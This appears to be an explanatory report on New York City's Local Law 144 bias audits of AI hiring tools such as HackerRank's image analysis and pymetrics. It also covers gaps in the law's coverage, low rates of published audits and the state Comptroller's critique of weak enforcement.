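HackerRank's image-analysis tool takes webcam pictures during a test. It flags a candidate if 90% of the pictures show no face, if any picture shows two or more faces, or if different faces appear at different times. HackerRank also lacked self-reported demographic details for this audit, so it used FairFace, a public collection of 108,501 face photos from Flickr that three people had labelled by race and sex. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) reports a selection rate and an impact ratio of 1.000 for every group.

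Gerchick and colleagues cite this result as an example of problematic test data. They question whether such audits have "any relationship whatsoever" to what a tool does in practice. Another of their examples, from a different auditor, used scores from a random number generator. Only 16% of the audit reports they collected used test data.

Their objection is sound in this case. The tool mainly checks whether a face is present, and HackerRank tested it on a collection of face photos. Real candidates sit in badly lit rooms, lean out of the frame and use cheap cameras. If the tool fails more often on darker skin, the difference would be likely to appear in those conditions. Single photos also can't test the check for a change of person, which compares pictures taken throughout a session. The tool might mistake one candidate for two people more often in some groups than in others, and this audit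 would not reveal it.

HackerRank describes sampling 100 images per category, but the tables list 2,000 for each of the fourteen combinations of race and sex in FairFace. The Asian total of 16,000 is possible only if it includes the photos of Middle Eastern people, whom the federal categories count as white. FairFace has no Native American, Pacific Islander or multiracial category, so the audit has no results for those groups.

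All three parts of the audit passed, but BABL AI warned that the data were limited in amount and quality. It also included a note defining a "Minor Qualification" as a pass with "significant limitations". The 2024 audit was already the second, but in an FAQ updated in August 2025, HackerRank still describes test data as an arrangement for "this first year", after which customers will probably need to supply historical data.

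### pymetrics

Candidates assessed by pymetrics play short games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The vendor builds a separate model for each role by having an employer's successful staff play the same games and comparing their results with those of a baseline group. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, tested the models on 474,711 applicants from 2024. It counted applicants as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile on the model for their job, the default threshold for "Recommend".

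The 2025 audit has higher ratios than Gem's. Women have a ratio of 0.992. Among the racial groups compared, Black applicants have the highest selection rate, 59.0%, and Asian applicants have the lowest ratio, 0.914. In the table combining sex and race, the lowest ratio is 0.917, for Hispanic men. But race is unknown for 317,513 people, or two thirds of the total. Even if they have the same racial mix as the rest, the Asian ratio could lie between 0.30 and 1.44.

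Here the 2% option removes a group large enough to measure. Harver had 2,440 multiracial applicants, who made up 1.6% of those with a known race. Their selection rate was 52.7%, lower than that of any group included in the comparison, which gives a ratio of 0.89. A six-point gap with this many people is very unlikely to be due to chance. DCWP set the cut-off as a share of the data rather than a number of people, so auditors may leave out larger groups when the dataset is larger.

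Standard Chartered's copy opens with pymetrics' guide for readers, *Understanding Your Assessment*, which colour-codes impact ratios. Ratios from 0.9 to 1.0 are green, for "No Evidence of Bias", and those from 0.8 to 0.9 are yellow, for evidence of bias above the legal threshold. Every ratio in the tables is green, but the multiracial group's would have been yellow. The guide concludes that the audit shows the tools to be "fair and unbiased", while BABL AI's report, later in the same file, states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free".

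The 2023 edition that Paramount posted contains errors that BABL AI should have caught. The table by sex has 197,821 men. The combined table leaves out everybody whose race is unknown, yet it has 237,416 men. The counts and rates in the two tables would be consistent if somebody had swapped "male" and "female" in one of them.

The table by race has a different problem. pymetrics probably counted people whose sex was unknown as applicants but forgot to count them among the selected. The table's rate for white applicants implies that about 89,200 of 161,030 were selected. The combined table gives the same 89,200, but out of only 152,744 white men and women. If both tables were right, pymetrics would have rejected all 8,286 white applicants whose sex was unknown, and the same pattern holds for every other racial group. Excluding applicants of unknown sex lowers the Asian ratio from 0.917 to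 about 0.895 and raises the Black ratio from 0.915 to about 0.94. Asian applicants would then have the lowest ratio instead of Black applicants, but the tool would still pass.

### One audit for many models

Pooling matters even more for pymetrics than for Eightfold, because each role has its own model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from December 2018 to December 2022, and the last year of that data is the year the 2023 audit covers. The paper's pooled results are similar to the audit's. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, and no group's ratio was below 0.8.

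They then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. By that test, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false positives, and correcting for this reduced the share to 10.6%. That share varied by occupation, and was 3.1% for sales positions, for example, and 16.7% for computing and mathematical ones. Almost a third of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them.

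*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the same researchers for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explains how pooling can hide this. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out in the average. The researchers estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most favoured group.

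The study is limited because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race, many applicants were outside the United States, and Harver may have changed its models since 2022. But during the study period, pymetrics was already trying to remove bias from each model it built, and Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact. Harver has the data to repeat their analysis for the 2024 applicants, but neither Local Law 144 nor BABL AI's criteria require it to.

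## What the law leaves out and how few employers publish audits

A vendor or an employer chose to commission each of these audits. Local Law 144 requires audits only for tools that meet a narrow definition, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's rules give that phrase a strict meaning, which Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, set out in full. The software has to produce a simplified output, such as a score, tag or ranking, and the employer has to do one of three things with it:

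- rely on the output alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
- use it to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgement

Suppose a recruiter considers a match score, a résumé and a phone interview. The law covers the tool that produces the score if the score counts for 40% of the decision and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. Few recruiters are likely to use explicit weights like these, so an employer can often describe the same process as covered or not covered.

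Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers could use identical models yet have different legal duties. This is why HackerRank's advice about its plagiarism detector depends on what customers do with a flag. It also helps explain why BABL AI's Eightfold report expressly takes no position on whether the model is a covered tool, since an auditor working for a vendor can't know how much weight each customer gives the score.

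The rules exclude some software no matter how employers use it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model falls outside the definition if people set its weights by hand, even if they chose those weights to discriminate.

### How the rules took shape

DCWP first asked for comments in June 2022, on a proposal about penalties. Brown's testimony in *Local Law 144 of 2021* (Brown, 2022) mostly asked what an audit would have to involve, including whether an employer's own staff could count as independent auditors and whether one firm could both advise a client and audit it. It didn't discuss which tools the law should cover. Brown also wanted DCWP to allow inferred demographic data where employers had none, as long as auditors measured and justified the limits of the method. He warned that vendors often customise their tools for large clients, so a vendor's audit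 could miss bias in the customised version.

One of his questions was about BABL AI's own method. He asked whether an auditor could verify tests that a vendor or employer had already run, or had to run them again. DCWP never gave a clear answer.

The definition became the main dispute once DCWP published draft rules. Brown wrote in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021* (October 2022) that the definition left "serious loopholes". For example, an employer could show recruiters a personality score as part of a candidate's profile and claim exemption because the recruiters also looked at other things. His letter refers to tools that "overrule or modify" a recruiter's decision, whereas the final rule has only "overrule", so the test seems to have narrowed.

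BABL AI objected again after the second draft. In *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, Brown (2023) said that in the firm's experience employers very rarely use a tool in any of the three ways. He urged DCWP to delete the three-part test, reasoning that employers buy these tools because they expect substantial help from them. A wider definition would also have brought BABL AI more customers, but groups that don't sell audits wanted the same change.

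Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments from that January 2023 round. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, which often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" requirement because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and DCWP did. Few comments came from unions or other labour groups. Civil society organisations disagreed over whether to fix the law or scrap it, and one local coalition opposed the law because it did not cover software that assigns work or disciplines employees.

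The researchers also interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Those familiar with the law's drafting said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that this lobbying narrowed it until most companies considered their tools exempt. The comments clearly show what industry wanted, but how much its lobbying changed the text is harder to establish. DCWP's first draft already had a strict test, and some of the researchers had submitted comments of their own.

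The first draft of the rules from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) would have let employers use auditors from inside the company, provided they had not worked on the tool. Brown and others objected, and DCWP tightened the rule. At the January hearing, recorded in *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), the payroll and HR company ADP asked for the earlier version back. Its privacy chief, Jason Albert, argued that a company's own experts often understood its systems best and that outside AI auditing was still a young industry. DCWP kept the stricter rule.

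### The case for a narrow rule

Vendors and hiring platforms told DCWP that the law was too broad and too onerous. Albert made the fullest argument about cost, though his testimony was about pooled audits rather than the definition. He said that making every employer audit the same tool separately would put "a substantial burden on small and medium sized businesses". Fewer employers would then use tools that, in ADP's view, benefit both employers and candidates. The same reasoning supports a narrow definition, because each additional tool covered means another audit every year.

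In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then headed DCWP, similarly told the City Council that the department had sought to balance the needs of businesses with the rights of applicants.

It is sensible to exempt scores that recruiters barely look at, because they can't do much harm and auditing them would waste money. But the three-part test doesn't reliably separate these scores from influential ones. A ranking can decide whose résumé a recruiter opens first, even if the recruiter gives the rank no weight when comparing the candidates they have read about. Merve Hickok, a researcher on AI ethics and former HR practitioner, also disputed the claim about burden at the hearing. She said that employers already have a duty not to discriminate and have monitored selection rates for decades.

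### What a bias audit doesn't test

Even for a covered tool, the law requires tests only by sex and by race or ethnicity. Groves and colleagues list age, disability and religion among the protected traits it omits. Wright and colleagues describe a 2023 settlement with the EEOC as the first case of algorithmic hiring bias. That case concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and such a system could have had good impact ratios by sex and race.

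Disability is probably harder to test for, because conditions vary widely and many applicants won't disclose one. ForHumanity, which writes audit criteria, commented in June 2022 on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), which set penalties under three unrelated laws. It argued that systems designed to find the "best fit" often exclude disabled and neurodivergent people. Someone with an unusual speech pattern or work history may score badly because few people in the system's data resemble them.

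The audits also don't test whether a tool works. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about her team's study of two algorithmic personality tests. One of them, Crystal, often produced a different personality profile when the researchers submitted the same résumé as plain text instead of a PDF. A tool that gave everybody random scores would pass a bias audit, although it would be useless to employers and unfair to good candidates.

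A bias audit examines selection rates, but some legal disputes about hiring software concern other issues. Kistler v. Eightfold AI, for example, rests on credit-reporting law, which concerns people's rights over the reports that companies compile about them.

Because the law has no pass mark, a bad result has no automatic consequence. Illinois, by contrast, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, apparently a lower threshold than New York's, but it requires notices rather than audits.

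### How many employers publish audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits as a job seeker would. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit and the notice that candidates must receive. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
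|---|---|---|---|
| Listing jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not listing jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that the researchers thought met the law's requirements.

The true share among the city's employers may well be lower than 5%. Most of the sample came from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates and from popular providers of internships, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers from a pilot study, in which they had already found audits at 14 employers. They then drew 391 names at random from a list of 511. If all 14 were on that list, about 11 would have ended up in the sample and could account for most of the 18 audits.

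Some employers may have complied without the students noticing. Employers can send the notice directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for any jobs. The documents were also hard to find. Some employers put them in a website's footer or a careers FAQ. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits.

Gerchick and colleagues, who searched later and for longer, found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The comparison overstates the gap because such software may do nothing the law covers, and some of the companies may not hire in the city.

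BABL AI produced about seven of the reports in their collection, or 16%, in a field of 11 auditors. It may have done many more audits for clients who never published them.

Employers that publish one audit don't always publish the next. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool and so not needed a new audit.

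### Why a missing audit proves nothing

An employer without a public audit might not use hiring software at all, or might have decided that its software is exempt. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that is hard to find, or have seen the results and chosen to keep them private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers who publish audits, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them use a covered tool.

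The researchers worked with Consumer Reports to email employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. An employer that does this complies with the law without needing an audit. The 23 may have been right, but neither the researchers nor a job seeker could check.

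Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. The real maximum could be higher, because the law doesn't say whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring one.

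In one set of 13 distinct audit reports, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which fits the idea that employers publish mainly good results. But in a larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers clearly publish unflattering figures, although many of those low ratios may come from very small groups.

### The state Comptroller's audit

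The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, can demand information that researchers can't get. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review that found DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 ineffective. State auditors had interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated one of its compliance checks.

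DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To test the system, state auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, and posed as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the busiest bias auditors under the law, which stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

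DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The state auditors counted potential violations rather than companies, and nobody has established that each one broke the law. Still, a gap this large suggests DCWP's check was superficial. Its staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

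All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The check could therefore find poor audits, but not employers that used a covered tool without an audit. DCWP also did not routinely track when companies' audits expired.

### Recommendations and DCWP's reply

The Comptroller's 13 recommendations included clear instructions for filing complaints, a central record of complaints, and staff training so that they reach the right people. The Comptroller also wanted DCWP to find out why so few people complain, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and to involve the technology office when judging tools and audits. Investigators should interview employers, read technical documents and ask for demonstrations of the software. These steps would be particularly useful for deciding whether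 the law covers a tool, since that depends on what recruiters do with its output.

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely, and monitor the annual deadline. But it declined to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found, though it said it might review some of them.

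DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is fair, since Mayuga had told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no extra resources for the law. The claim about non-compliance is weak, because DCWP had looked for violations mainly through a complaint system that lost most of the test calls. Applicants also rarely know enough to complain, because they would have to find out that software had scored them and that the employer gave the score more weight than anything else.

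Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no authority to investigate proactively, but the state auditors found that the department has that authority and rarely uses it.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since changed direction. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, including a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, as Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports. That was a wage case, but it suggests DCWP can now handle data-heavy investigations.

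Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November 2026 WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools, along with their pricing algorithms and customer-service chatbots. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

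There is little sign yet of what this means for bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when their study appeared in June 2025, and the state auditors described such actions as rare. In August 2026, lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation still called enforcement "quiet" and cited no case under the law. It is unclear whether DCWP has brought one since. If Levine wants to enforce the law, he could begin with the potential violations that the department declined to investigate fully before he arrived.
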